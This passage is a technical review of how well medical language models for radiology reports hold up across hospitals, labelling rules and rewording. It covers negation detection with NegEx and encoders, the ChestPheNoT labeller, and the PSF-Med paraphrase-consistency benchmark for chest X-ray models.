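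The summaries were scored with F1-RadGraph, which uses a program to extract the findings, and the relations between them, from both the generated and the real impression, then measures how well the two sets match. The model scored 35.1 out of 100 on head CT, 27.4 on head MRI and 16.3 on CT of other body parts, so changing the body part lowered the score more than changing the type of scan. That makes sense because a bleed in the brain has much the same name on CT and MRI, while a report on the abdomen describes different organs and diseases.

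The model scored 25.9 on MRI of other body parts, well above its score for CT of other body parts, even though the MRI reports differ from the training data in both scan type and body part. Van Veen and colleagues suggest that the length of the findings and the number of body parts in each group may explain this. They didn't train a separate model on each kind of scan, so they can't rule out that some kinds are harder to summarise. If a model trained on abdominal CT also scored poorly on abdominal CT, unfamiliarity would explain less of the drop.

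New vocabulary can't be the whole explanation either. Before the head CT training, the model had already been pretrained on clinical text from the same collection, including reports on other body parts. Its training data therefore included the words, but it had not been trained to select which abdominal findings belonged in a conclusion. When the other scans were added to the training data, its head CT score rose slightly to 36.4.

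### The same hospital, different labelling rules

The most recent comparison shows how much accuracy a model can lose when the labelling rules change. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented small language models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The largest has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It searches a chest X-ray report for 13 findings, labels each mentioned finding as present, absent or uncertain, and copies out the supporting text.

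The team trained the models on 22,000 Boston reports with silver labels. CheXbert supplied the findings and their status. A much larger model with 72 billion parameters proposed the supporting text, and the team kept only passages that appeared word for word in the report. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that matched the silver labels and had the right format. The finished model answers five times per report and keeps a finding and its status only if at least three of the answers agree on them.

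Yu and colleagues tested their models and several others on three sets of reports with human labels:

- 685 Boston reports labelled under the Stanford rules
- 350 Boston reports labelled under the rules of MAPLEZ, another labelling project
- 200 reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also labelled under the MAPLEZ rules

In the table, "detection" is the F1 score for findings that are present, pooled across all findings. "Status" is the average of three F1 scores, one each for present, absent and uncertain. NegBio is an older rule-based labeller, and Qwen2.5-7B is a general model prompted with instructions and one worked example.

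| Program | Score | Boston, Stanford rules | Boston, MAPLEZ rules | NIH, MAPLEZ rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | Detection | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| | Status | 94.8 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Stanford labeller | Detection | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| | Status | 78.2 | 43.3 | 49.5 |
| NegBio | Detection | 84.4 | 71.1 | not given |
| | Status | 80.4 | 43.8 | not given |
| ChestPheNoT (3 billion) | Detection | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
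| | Status | 89.8 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Detection | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| | Status | 65.0 | 51.8 | 47.6 |

CheXbert scored 5.5 points lower on detection and 37.9 lower on status in the last column than in the first, but all of the detection loss and most of the status loss appeared in the middle column, where the labelling rules had changed and the hospital hadn't. On detection, it lost 8.0 points there and regained 2.5 at NIH. On status, it lost 27.9 points there and another 10.0 at NIH. The Stanford labeller did better on NIH reports than on Boston reports under the same rules, by 7.7 points on detection and 6.2 on status. The two Boston sets have only 62 reports in common, so differences between the samples may explain some of CheXbert's 28-point drop in status, but probably not most of it.

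CheXbert's developers trained it on Stanford reports, so its 88.1 on the Boston reports is already a score at another hospital, though that first test set uses the same labelling rules as CheXbert. On nearly the same Boston reports, *CheXbert* gives the model an F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.805 for a radiologist whose labels the developers checked against another radiologist's. The 0.798 is lower than the 88.1 because CheXbert's developers gave rare and common findings equal weight and also counted negated and uncertain findings, whereas the detection score of Yu and colleagues pools only the findings that are present.

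Unlike the Stanford rules, the MAPLEZ rules can count a finding as uncertain when the report says only that something is "stable" or "unchanged", which affects both scores. Yu and colleagues also merged some overlapping findings for this comparison, leaving 12 instead of 13. This can make detection easier, because a program no longer loses marks for choosing the wrong one of two related findings. Uncertain labels made up 13% of the labelled findings in the first Boston set, 18% in the second and 26% at NIH. "Uncertain" was the weakest category for every program the team examined in detail. The NIH reports also contained extra spaces around punctuation and masks over identifying details, which no radiologist had typed.

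The new model's detection score was slightly higher at NIH than on the first Boston set. At NIH it also beat CheXbert, which supplied its silver labels, by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.7), but it had no clear advantage on status. Before reinforcement learning, it scored about the same as CheXbert on the NIH reports. The team trained each version only once, so the improvement may not be due to reinforcement learning.

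Without any training on reports, the same 3-billion-parameter base model scored 56.5 on detection in the first Boston set and 54.1 at NIH. Training on Boston reports raised those scores by 27.7 and 30.5 points. Some of that gain surely came from learning the output format, which is the same everywhere. But if the model had mostly memorised Boston's house style, it should have gained less at NIH than in Boston.

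Qwen2.5-7B's detection score barely changed, perhaps because the model had never trained on the Stanford labels and so hadn't learned their conventions. That stability is of little use by itself, because the model still scored 11.5 points below CheXbert at NIH. Its status score fell by 17.4 points.

Differing definitions also affected the results for supporting text. More than 99% of the passages that the new model cited at NIH appeared in the report. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, accepted 89% of them as support for a present finding and 96% for an absent one, but only 42% for an uncertain one. About two thirds of the passages cited for uncertain findings contained words such as "stable", which the MAPLEZ rules allow as a sign of uncertainty but the judge was instructed to reject. On a stricter score that requires both the right status and acceptable evidence, the new model got 47.5, compared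 with 39.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.2 for a related model about 23 times its size.

### Where little was lost

The smallest loss was in *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, where a program sorted reports from King's College Hospital in London into normal and abnormal with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.991. On 500 reports from another London hospital trust, Guy's and St Thomas', the AUC differed by 0.001. Neuroradiologists labelled both sets under the same rules, and the share of abnormal reports was similar, at 38% and 43%. The training reports came from 17 neuroradiologists with different reporting styles, so they already included some variety.

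AUC may slightly overstate the program's performance. It depends only on ranking, so a program can score just as well at a new hospital and still raise too many or too few alarms there, because the right cut-off has changed. When neuroradiologists judged 250 King's scans from the images instead of the reports, the AUC dropped to 0.973, a larger drop than the change of hospital caused.

Variety in the training data also helped in an older study of breast pathology reports, which describe tissue samples rather than scans. In *Do neural information extraction algorithms generalize across institutions?*, Santus, Li and colleagues (2019) gathered 24,881 reports from seven hospitals and labelled nine attributes of cancer and abnormal cells. They trained the same kind of neural network on reports from one, two or four hospitals. Accuracy across hospitals was 93.87% with one training hospital, 95.7%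 with two and 96% with four. This cut errors by about a third, and most of the improvement came from adding the second hospital.

Santus and colleagues found that adding hospitals to the training data improved accuracy at hospitals kept out of training, but not at those already included. If the gain had come just from having more reports, accuracy should probably have risen at the included hospitals too, unless it had no room left to improve.

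A newer system for heart scan reports also stayed fairly accurate on external data. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, from 2025, describes a large language model fine-tuned to identify 31 heart conditions in MRI reports. In the external set, the impressions were about a third shorter and the conditions occurred at different rates. The average F1 there was 0.78 for detecting a condition, 0.97 for its certainty and 0.96 for its severity, generally a little below the main campus results.

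The simplest difference between large and small losses is the number of categories a program has to choose from. The London program had to make only one broad distinction. In the Swiss swap, the visiting model was behind by 5 and 9 points with two categories, and by 9 and 14 with four. F1 for non-acute reports in the Emory study fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* describes a program that assigns injury codes to trauma patients. Its F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.68 on 244 patients at another centre, where the data contained 83 codes. With more categories, a small difference in wording can more easily change the answer, but there are also fewer training examples for each category and more chances for annotators to disagree.

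The loss also depends on the task. Xie and colleagues found that performance dropped less at a new hospital when the task was to copy out a phrase than when it was to judge a whole note. Some apparent successes also depend on the choice of score. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a model that checks reports for mistakes had a rounded accuracy of 1.00 on 44,839 reports from another centre, but 0.94 when each category counted equally.

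The Swiss results show that shared labelling rules don't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, and the Emory results show that a pretrained encoder doesn't either. The London test had both, along with similar patients, reports by many authors and an easy question, so it's a poor guide to how much accuracy the program would lose if a hospital in another country used it to find one rare kind of stroke.

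### How to isolate the wording

A study could separate these causes in four steps:

1. The same annotators label reports from hospitals A and B under one set of rules, without knowing where each report came from.
2. Researchers train one model at each hospital, on equal numbers of reports, and test both models at both hospitals.
3. They repeat the comparison on reports matched for type of scan, findings and severity.
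4. Radiologists rewrite some of B's reports in A's house style without changing the content, and the researchers test A's model on both versions.

Suppose hospital A's model scores 0.90 at A and 0.75 at hospital B, a loss of 0.15. B's own model scores only 0.82 at B, so 0.08 of the loss arises because B's reports are harder even for a local model. The other 0.07 comes from using an outside model. On matched reports, the outside model is only 0.05 behind the local one, so the mix of cases explains 0.02 of that gap. Rewriting the matched reports in A's style then raises the outside model's score by 0.03. In this invented example, wording accounts for about a fifth of the original loss, though a simple comparison of the two hospitals would have attributed all of it to wording.

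Mottin and colleagues came closest to this design, with shared guidelines and models swapped in both directions, but they didn't rewrite any reports. Another option is to stay at one hospital and keep chosen words out of the training data. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) did this with BERT models that detect errors in reports, including wrong severity words. A model caught 96.2% of the test errors involving "mild" and "severe" when those words were in its training data, but 71.7% when both were withheld. For "faint" and "intense", the drop was only from 97.1% to 95.6%.

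Even this design doesn't completely isolate the effect of vocabulary, because withholding words also removes examples of the task. The model trained without "mild" and "severe" also got worse at severity errors involving other words. Judging from the published averages, its recall on those errors fell from about 91% to 78.9%, half the drop on the withheld words. When the team withheld "mild" and "intense", the model's performance fell almost as much on the words that remained in training as on the missing ones. "Faint" and "intense" accounted for far fewer test errors than "mild" and "severe", 136 compared with 417. If the training data had similar proportions, withholding them would have removed far fewer examples. A fairer test would replace the withheld examples with an equal number of severity errors that use other words.

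## Why are negation and doubt so easily misread?

Radiologists use much of a report to say what the patient does not have. In the 6,000 reports used for *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, the earlier of the two Taiwanese studies, 39% of the mentions of 12 alert terms were either negated or part of doubtful remarks unrelated to any abnormal finding. For "pneumothorax", the share was 76%.

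### How NegEx decides

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, described NegEx, a short set of rules that many later programs copy or extend. It takes one sentence at a time, without punctuation, in which another program has already marked the findings and diseases. It then works in three steps:

1. It ignores phrases that only look like denials, such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative".
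2. It searches for a *trigger*, which is a phrase such as "no" or "without" before a finding, or one of a second group of phrases after it.
3. It marks the finding as absent if no more than five words separate it from the trigger.

NegEx correctly interprets "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", meaning there was no bluish skin, thickened fingertips or swelling. "Cyanosis" directly follows "no", and three words separate "no" from "edema". Both terms are within the limit, so NegEx marks them as absent.

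The rule fails on "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", which describes a patient with clear lungs and a fast heartbeat. Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so the rule marks the fast heartbeat as absent too. A limit of three words would prevent this error, but it would miss "edema" in the first sentence if the doctor added one more item to the list.

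Later versions end the span at certain words. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists", where the span ends at "but" and so leaves out pneumonia. Ending the span at "and" would be less reliable, because in "no fever and chills" the "no" applies to both symptoms.

*MultiCaRe-Thorax*, from 2026, still uses a fixed span. Its labeller checks the 50 characters before a finding for words such as "no". It got 94 of 100 deliberately difficult sentences right, and in the other six a long clause put the negating word more than 50 characters before the finding. A negating word can also be within range but not apply to the finding. In one of the team's examples, "No focal consolidation; however, pneumonia cannot be completely excluded", the "No" falls within 50 characters of "pneumonia". Taken literally, the published formula would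 mark the pneumonia as absent. Either the program has another rule for such cases, or the team accepts "absent" as the label for a doubtful finding.

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries in Pittsburgh. NegEx found 78% of the absent findings, and 84% of the findings it marked as absent really were. The program it replaced had only six triggers and applied each one through to the end of the sentence. That program found 88% of the absent findings, but only 68% of the findings it marked as absent really were.

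Three triggers, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of the findings NegEx correctly marked as absent. But 19 of the 343 absent findings were in sentences with no listed trigger, so NegEx could not detect them. That share is probably higher in ordinary text, because the team chose half the test sentences for containing a listed phrase.

A longer list of phrases doesn't always help. The team had set NegEx to ignore "no further", so it missed several denials of bleeding and seizures. The doctors who judged the test sentences counted "no further seizures" as a denial because they were asking about the current visit. A researcher looking for patients who had ever had a seizure would instead count the phrase as evidence of one.

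Translating negation triggers into another language can make them less precise. In *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, Skeppstedt (2011) translated the triggers into Swedish. Recall on sentences containing a trigger stayed at about 82%, but precision was 75% instead of 84%. The Swedish "utan" can mean "without" or "but". "Icke" means "non-" or "not", and as a trigger it was wrong all seven times it appeared, in phrases like "icke allergisk astma" (non-allergic asthma), which names a disease the patient has. The Swedish notes also seem to have contained more expressions of doubt, which contributed to the lower precision.

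### The same rules on other notes

Negation systems that score well on one collection of medical text can score much lower on another. By 2014, many published systems had F1 scores above 90, and many developers considered negation a solved problem. *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) tested that belief on four collections. An unmodified version of NegEx scored 95.3 on its developers' test set but 62.3 on SHARP, a collection of radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle.

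The team also trained statistical classifiers that used the words and grammar around each finding. The table gives the classifiers' scores on the SHARP test notes. i2b2 is mostly discharge summaries, while MiPACQ mixes clinical notes with encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions.

| System | F1 on SHARP |
|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unmodified | 62.3 |
| Classifier trained on the NegEx test set | 58.6 |
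| Classifier trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 |
| Classifier trained on i2b2 | 74.7 |
| Classifier trained on all three | 79.0 |
| Classifier trained on SHARP | 93.5 |
| Classifier trained on all four | 89.7 |
| Classifier trained on all four, with domain adaptation | 97.9 |

Part of NegEx's drop in F1 from 95.3 to 62.3 comes from denials being rarer in SHARP, not from differences in wording. Denials made up 20.7% of the findings in NegEx's own test set but only 4.2% in SHARP, which lowers F1 just as rarer pneumothorax did in the earlier example. If NegEx's precision and recall were both 95.3% on its own test set, the same error rates on SHARP would give an F1 of about 85. That leaves more than 20 points of the drop unexplained.

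The comparison between classifiers is cleaner because they were all tested on the same SHARP notes. The best classifier trained without SHARP data scored 79.0, significantly below the 93.5 of the one trained only on SHARP. The amount of training data can't explain this gap, because the SHARP training data had 918 denials and the three outside collections had about 4,700. The last three scores in the table are too close to rank, because the SHARP test notes contain only 48 denials and each one missed lowers recall by about two points.

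Adding training data from outside sources could lower a classifier's score. On the NegEx test set, a classifier trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4, while one trained on i2b2, MiPACQ and SHARP together scored 69.9 and one trained on MiPACQ alone scored 59.3. Without labelled local text, a developer would have had no obvious way to choose among these collections.

Some of these losses come from labelling rules. The i2b2 annotators marked "afebrile" (without fever) as an absent finding, while the other three projects counted a denial only if a separate word such as "no" expressed it. In one part of i2b2, 8.3% of denials were built into a single word or abbreviation. The projects also defined findings differently. In the NegEx test set, a whole statement such as "Right ventricular function is normal" could count as a finding.

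But labelling rules do not appear to be the main cause. SHARP and MiPACQ had the most similar rules for marking findings, yet the classifier trained on SHARP scored 61.2 on MiPACQ, the lowest of any system there. The one trained on i2b2, which had quite different rules, scored 71.9. Wu and colleagues also found that neither the length nor the type of finding explained the differences in performance.

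Wording explains at least one gap. "No" was among the strongest signals of negation in all four collections. "Denies", as in "patient denies chest pain", ranked roughly 10th to 30th in three of them but below 1,000th in SHARP, because radiologists rarely record what a patient told them and the cancer notes had only one example. A classifier trained on SHARP therefore had almost no chance to learn the word.

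### Encoders on new reports

Wu and colleagues' work predates encoders such as BERT, but better models still have the problem. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* cites a test by other researchers in which RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had an F1 of 0.95 on text like its training data and 0.583 on other text.

The Taiwanese team got a similar result with NegBERT, an encoder built for negation. A version trained on reviews scored 0.393 on their radiology reports. After they retrained it on their own reports, from which it learned their labelling rules as well as the hospital's wording, it scored 0.981. Before any adjustment, NegEx scored much higher than NegBERT, at 0.889, presumably because its developers had written its rules for clinical text. Adjusting those rules raised its score only to 0.921.

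Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, compared medspaCy, a rule-based program, with CAN-BERT, an encoder trained on two other collections of clinical text. They ran both on 984 reports from a US health system and checked the results against human labels for 2,800 randomly chosen terms, about 390 of which were negated.

| | medspaCy | CAN-BERT |
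|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.356 | 0.768 |
| Recall | 0.795 | 0.785 |
| F1 | 0.492 | 0.777 |

The two programs found almost the same share of negated terms, but medspaCy also wrongly marked 569 terms as absent, compared with 94 for CAN-BERT. In an alert system, each of those errors could suppress a warning. A search for absent findings using medspaCy would return mostly wrong results.

Labelling rules probably also contributed. Su and colleagues counted a term as absent only if the report said so explicitly, so they did not count "No clear pneumothorax" as a denial. A program that treats every "no" as a denial would be scored wrong on that phrase. They don't say how many such cases there were, and it would take a great many to explain 569 errors. They also chose the cut-off that gave CAN-BERT the best balance of true and false alarms, apparently using the test terms, which slightly inflates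 its results. Even so, nearly a quarter of the terms it labelled as absent were labelled wrongly.

### Symbols and shorthand

In the 2023 study, the symbols common in the Taiwanese reports, as in "Metastasis (−)", disrupted both NegEx and NegBio, which also analyses grammar. In "(−) fatty liver and (+) portal vein thrombosis", a program has to match each symbol to its finding without the help of a verb.

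NegEx also missed the negation in "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space after the list number, so "1.No" didn't match its trigger "no". Unrecognised triggers accounted for 21 of the 87 errors NegEx still made after the team had adjusted its rules. Another 16 were errors of scope, such as taking "No improvement of the tumor" to mean that there was no tumour. A person would hardly notice the missing space, and would understand at once that a tumour that hasn't improved is still there.

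Encoders trained on the hospital's own reports handle most of this. In the 2026 study, Weng and colleagues trained three encoders on 4,200 of the 6,000 reports and tested them on 1,200 others. The best version of each encoder trained on human labels reached an F1 between 0.982 and 0.985. GPT-5.3 Chat, prompted with ten examples, scored 0.974. Distilled encoders, which learned from a large language model's labels, scored between 0.924 and 0.972.

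These averages don't show the large loss on *telegraphic negation*, the denial of a finding by symbol or shorthand. The next table shows the share of the 169 telegraphic denials in the test reports that each encoder found, by who or what had labelled its training reports. The bottom row shows the share each large language model found when it processed the test reports itself.

| | Human labels | GPT-5.3 Chat labels | Gemma 4 labels | Qwen3.6-Plus labels |
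|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.968 | 0.661 | 0.870 | 0.690 |
| ALBERT | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.931 |
| The language model itself | – | 0.972 | 0.815 | 0.937 |

With labels from GPT-5.3 Chat instead of humans, BERT missed about 57 of the 169 telegraphic denials, up from about 5. Its overall F1 fell only from 0.985 to 0.949 because most of the denials in the test were full sentences, and it still found 99% of those.

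GPT-5.3 Chat found 97% of these denials in the test reports, so poor labelling of the shorthand does not easily explain BERT's large drop. Gemma 4 found only 82%, yet BERT did better with Gemma's labels. Weng and colleagues suggest noise in the labels, the loss of information when a model passes on only its final answer, or chance variation in training, but did not test which was responsible. The other two encoders lost at most about six points, so the large drop is a reason for caution about BERT and not a typical effect of distillation.

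The high scores are weak evidence of how well the encoders handle rare wording. All the reports came from three branches of one hospital group and were written by the same 78 doctors, and the team split the reports at random into training and test sets. An encoder could therefore learn a doctor's habits in training and then be tested on the same habits. Only nine alert terms in the test were in doubtful remarks unrelated to an abnormal finding, so a single mistake changed recall for that group by 11 points. No alert terms in the test were negated by a prefix, as in "nontumoral lesion".

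The earlier study used a somewhat harder test, training its models on reports found by searching for seven terms, including "fracture" and "pneumothorax", and testing them on reports found with five others, including "tumor" and "metastasis". ALBERT's word-level F1 fell by only 0.034. But radiologists deny a tumour in much the same words as a fracture, so this tested new diseases more than new ways of denying them.

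### What does "cannot be excluded" mean?

People usually agree when a report plainly denies a finding. In the NegEx study, pairs of doctors judged the same 200 sentences and disagreed on only one term. Across the full test, however, doctors marked 164 of the 1,235 findings "ambiguous". A program that sorts findings only into "absent" and "not absent" has to put these ambiguous findings into one of those two categories.

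Phrases like "cannot be excluded" are hard to classify because they can express either a suspicion or just a limit of the scan. The 2023 Taiwanese study has an example of each. In "Rt cerebellum acute infarct cannot be ruled out", the radiologist may suspect a stroke, so the team wanted an alert. In "Liver tumor cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT", the radiologist is pointing out that CT without contrast can miss liver tumours, which is true for any patient, so the team wanted no alert.

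Sometimes a sentence alone doesn't show how strongly the radiologist suspects a disease. The team gives two reports that both end with "Suggest V/Q scan to exclude small branch embolism if indicated". (A V/Q scan compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs.) One report first says that the CT shows no sign of a blood clot in the lung, so the suggestion is routine caution. The other first describes a questionable gap in an artery, so the suggestion follows a real suspicion. Because NegEx processes each sentence separately, it must give both suggestions the same label. An encoder that also receives the preceding sentence can at least use it to tell the two cases apart.

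Radiologists also hedge for reasons that don't appear in the text. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists doubt about the diagnosis, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes honest uncertainty from evasive wording, and notes that the latter doesn't protect radiologists from liability. Two radiologists could write "cannot be excluded" about the same image, one because of a faint shadow and the other out of habit. Neither a program nor a colleague can reliably tell which is which without knowing the author.

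Even "no evidence of", one of NegEx's three most productive triggers, has a disputed meaning. Su and colleagues used it as their example of an explicit denial, but *Radiology reporting*, an article on how radiologists write, includes it among phrases that make a report less certain. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* counted 79 uses of "no evidence of" and similar phrases as terms of uncertainty, along with 96 uses of phrases like "no significant" or "no definite". Taken literally, "no evidence of a fracture" leaves open the possibility of a fracture, though most doctors probably write it to mean that there is none.

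In the survey in *Communication in radiology*, radiologists and referring doctors gave "suggestive of" similar average certainty rankings, 7.8 and 7.59. Individual rankings varied widely, though, so the radiologist who writes a report and the clinician who reads it may still interpret the phrase differently. The result also can't be applied to "cannot be excluded", which is less clear about which way the radiologist is leaning.

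Disagreement between readers affects programs' scores. Skeppstedt had two doctors and one person without medical training label the Swedish sentences that contained triggers. In 72% of the cases where their labels conflicted, at least one of them had chosen "ambiguous". When the doctors' labels were used as the correct answers, the Swedish NegEx had a precision of 75.2% and a recall of 81.9%. With the other person's labels, the same output had a precision of 69.0% and a recall of 89.9%. Disagreement between readers may also explain some of the poor results for "uncertain" findings in newer systems such as ChestPheNoT.

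Careful reading can still settle some doubtful reports. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* found that 15.5% of the original reports left the diagnosis open. When reviewers reclassified the reports using set definitions of certainty, without looking at the scans again, the share fell to 12.0%. Their revised categories also agreed better with the patients' final diagnoses. So in a little under a quarter of the open cases, the report contained enough information for a firmer label, but the radiologist had worded it loosely. For the rest, "uncertain" may be the best label a program can give from the text.

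## What happens when only the wording changes?

Patients differ between hospitals, and labelling rules usually do too, so a comparison between hospitals doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Researchers can isolate it by keeping the same case and changing only the text. If a program given the same X-ray answers "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", neither the patient nor the labelling rules can explain the difference.

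Researchers can run such a test without knowing the right answer, because if a model gives opposite answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. Matching answers may still both be wrong, so the test measures consistency, not accuracy. It also works only if the two texts mean the same thing. And because many language models pick their words partly at random, researchers have to turn the randomness off or measure how often the answer changes when they submit the same text twice.

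### Nearly 93,000 reworded questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran this test on vision-language models in the preprint *PSF-Med*. They assembled 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. About four in five asked whether a finding was present. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged to have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This left 92,856 paraphrases, or about 3.5 per question.

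Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, agreed with the judge on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). No panel of doctors checked the pairs, and Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that a formal human check would strengthen the benchmark. The 8.4% disagreement is large because some of the tested models changed their answers for less than 8% of paraphrases.

The *flip rate* is how often a model changes its answer when a question is reworded without a change of meaning. On the Boston X-rays, it ranged from 3.3% to 36.8%. Sadanandan and Behzadan count nine models, but their results list ten. Two of the ten are versions of Google's MedGemma-4B that they fine-tuned, and these had the lowest flip rates, 3.3% and 4.2%. Among the models tested as released, MedGemma-4B had the lowest rate, 6.7%, and RadFM had the highest, 36.8%. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 19.3% and 22.8%, but they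 were tested only on 500 questions chosen for causing many flips in other models, so they can't be ranked against the rest.

A model with a low flip rate could still get many answers wrong. The fine-tuned version with the 3.3% flip rate in Boston had a rate of 10.3% on the Valencia X-rays, compared with 13.1% for MedGemma-4B. But it answered only 40.0% of the Valencia questions correctly.

### Which rewordings change the answer?

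Some kinds of rewording caused far more flips than others.

| What changed | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | "cardiomegaly" became "enlarged heart" | 6–8% |
| Sentence structure | Clauses in a different order | 10–15% |
| How the question asks about presence | "Is there X?" became "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% |

The low rate for synonyms would be expected from pretraining. The models were much more sensitive to phrases such as "any sign of", which contain no medical vocabulary.

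Some of those flips may be reasonable. "Is there any sign of a pneumothorax?" arguably sets a lower bar than "Is there a pneumothorax?", and a careful radiologist who sees a faint line might answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The judge that was supposed to remove such pairs was itself a language model and may have missed some. In one published flip, MedGemma-4B answered "no" about atelectasis (partial or complete deflation of a lung) and "yes" about "lung collapse". This paraphrase is ambiguous because the benchmark elsewhere uses "collapsed lung" to mean pneumothorax.

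It's also unclear which paraphrases the 25–35% describes. Sadanandan and Behzadan state that the judge rejected 93.3% of paraphrases with a negation pattern, yet they count 16,714 of them in the final benchmark. GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 negation paraphrases to leave that many, but six paraphrases per question come to only about 161,000 of all kinds. The order of the three rows is probably more reliable than the figure in the last row.

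### Several flip rates for the same model

*PSF-Med* gives more than one flip rate for the same model on Boston X-rays. The two released sizes of MedGemma show the problem.

| Where the figure appears | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Tests with altered images | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Results with confidence intervals | 15.6% | 8.1% |

Part of the difference comes from counting. The main results give the share of paraphrases that changed the answer. Other results give the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase did, and that share rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase independently has a probability $p$ of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ does so is

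$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In a separate analysis, 4.8% of paraphrases changed MedGemma-4B's answer. At that rate, the formula predicts that answers would flip on 13.7% of questions with three paraphrases, 17.9% with four and 21.8% with five. The observed rates were a little lower, at 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2%, presumably because flips cluster on the same difficult questions.

The smaller model is more consistent in the first row but less consistent in the other two. Counting alone can't easily explain this, so the questions must have differed as well. The tests with altered images used 2,499 Boston questions about the presence of a finding, but the final benchmark contains only 956. Those results probably come from an earlier version, perhaps before the judge had removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. If so, some of the "flips" were correct answers to a different question. Flip rates from *PSF-Med*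 can therefore be compared only within one set of results.

### Consistent answers without the image

A model that answered "no" to every question would have a flip rate of zero but be useless. To test whether consistent answers depended on the X-ray, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced it with a blank image or another patient's X-ray and asked the same questions.

| | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
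|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate with the real X-ray | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of the three, but 85% of its answers stayed the same without an X-ray. Its consistency may come partly from answering certain questions the same way regardless of the image.

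The 85% is hard to interpret without a baseline, however. Suppose the right answer is "no" for 80% of the questions, and a model always answers "no" to a blank image. Even if it interpreted every real X-ray perfectly, 80% of its answers would be the same with and without the image. A fairer test would use equal numbers of X-rays with and without each finding. MedGemma-27B was the most accurate of the three on questions with verified answers, at 74.8%, but Sadanandan and Behzadan concede that accuracy alone can't show whether the model relied on the image or on how common each finding is.

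They also suggest a trade-off, in which models that rely more on the image are more sensitive to phrasing. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only three models, and one of them, CheXagent, had the highest flip rate but only a middling dependence on the image. Two other results suggest the opposite. With a blank image, MedGemma-4B's flip rate on questions about presence rose to 44.3%, so the real X-ray was making its answers more stable. And in 200 Valencia cases, the area a radiologist had marked as abnormal received less of the model's attention when the answer flipped (8.4% coverage, versus 14.2% when it didn't). Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but this pattern suggests that flips happen when the model makes poor use of the image.

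### An internal feature tied to formal phrasing

Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 158 clear flips in MedGemma-4B's answers to see what changed inside the model. At each of its 34 layers, the model represents text as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. It had 16,384 features, with about 77 active for each piece of text.

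Feature 3818 at layer 17 often had sharply different values for the original question and the paraphrase. It responded to formality. Its value was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" The word "evidence" alone didn't produce a high value, since "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave 342 but "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68. High values tended to go with more cautious answers, usually "no".

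To test whether the feature causes flips or is only correlated with them, the researchers took each of the 158 flips and removed only the feature's change from the model's internal numbers for the paraphrase. On average, this undid 44.8% of the shift in the model's preference between "yes" and "no". It restored the original answer in 23 cases (15%). The feature is therefore one cause of flips in this model, but most of the 158 had other causes as well.

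They then set the feature to zero for every question. As an alternative, they rewrote every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which requires no access to the model's internals.

| Boston X-rays, 4,407 questions | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Questions rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

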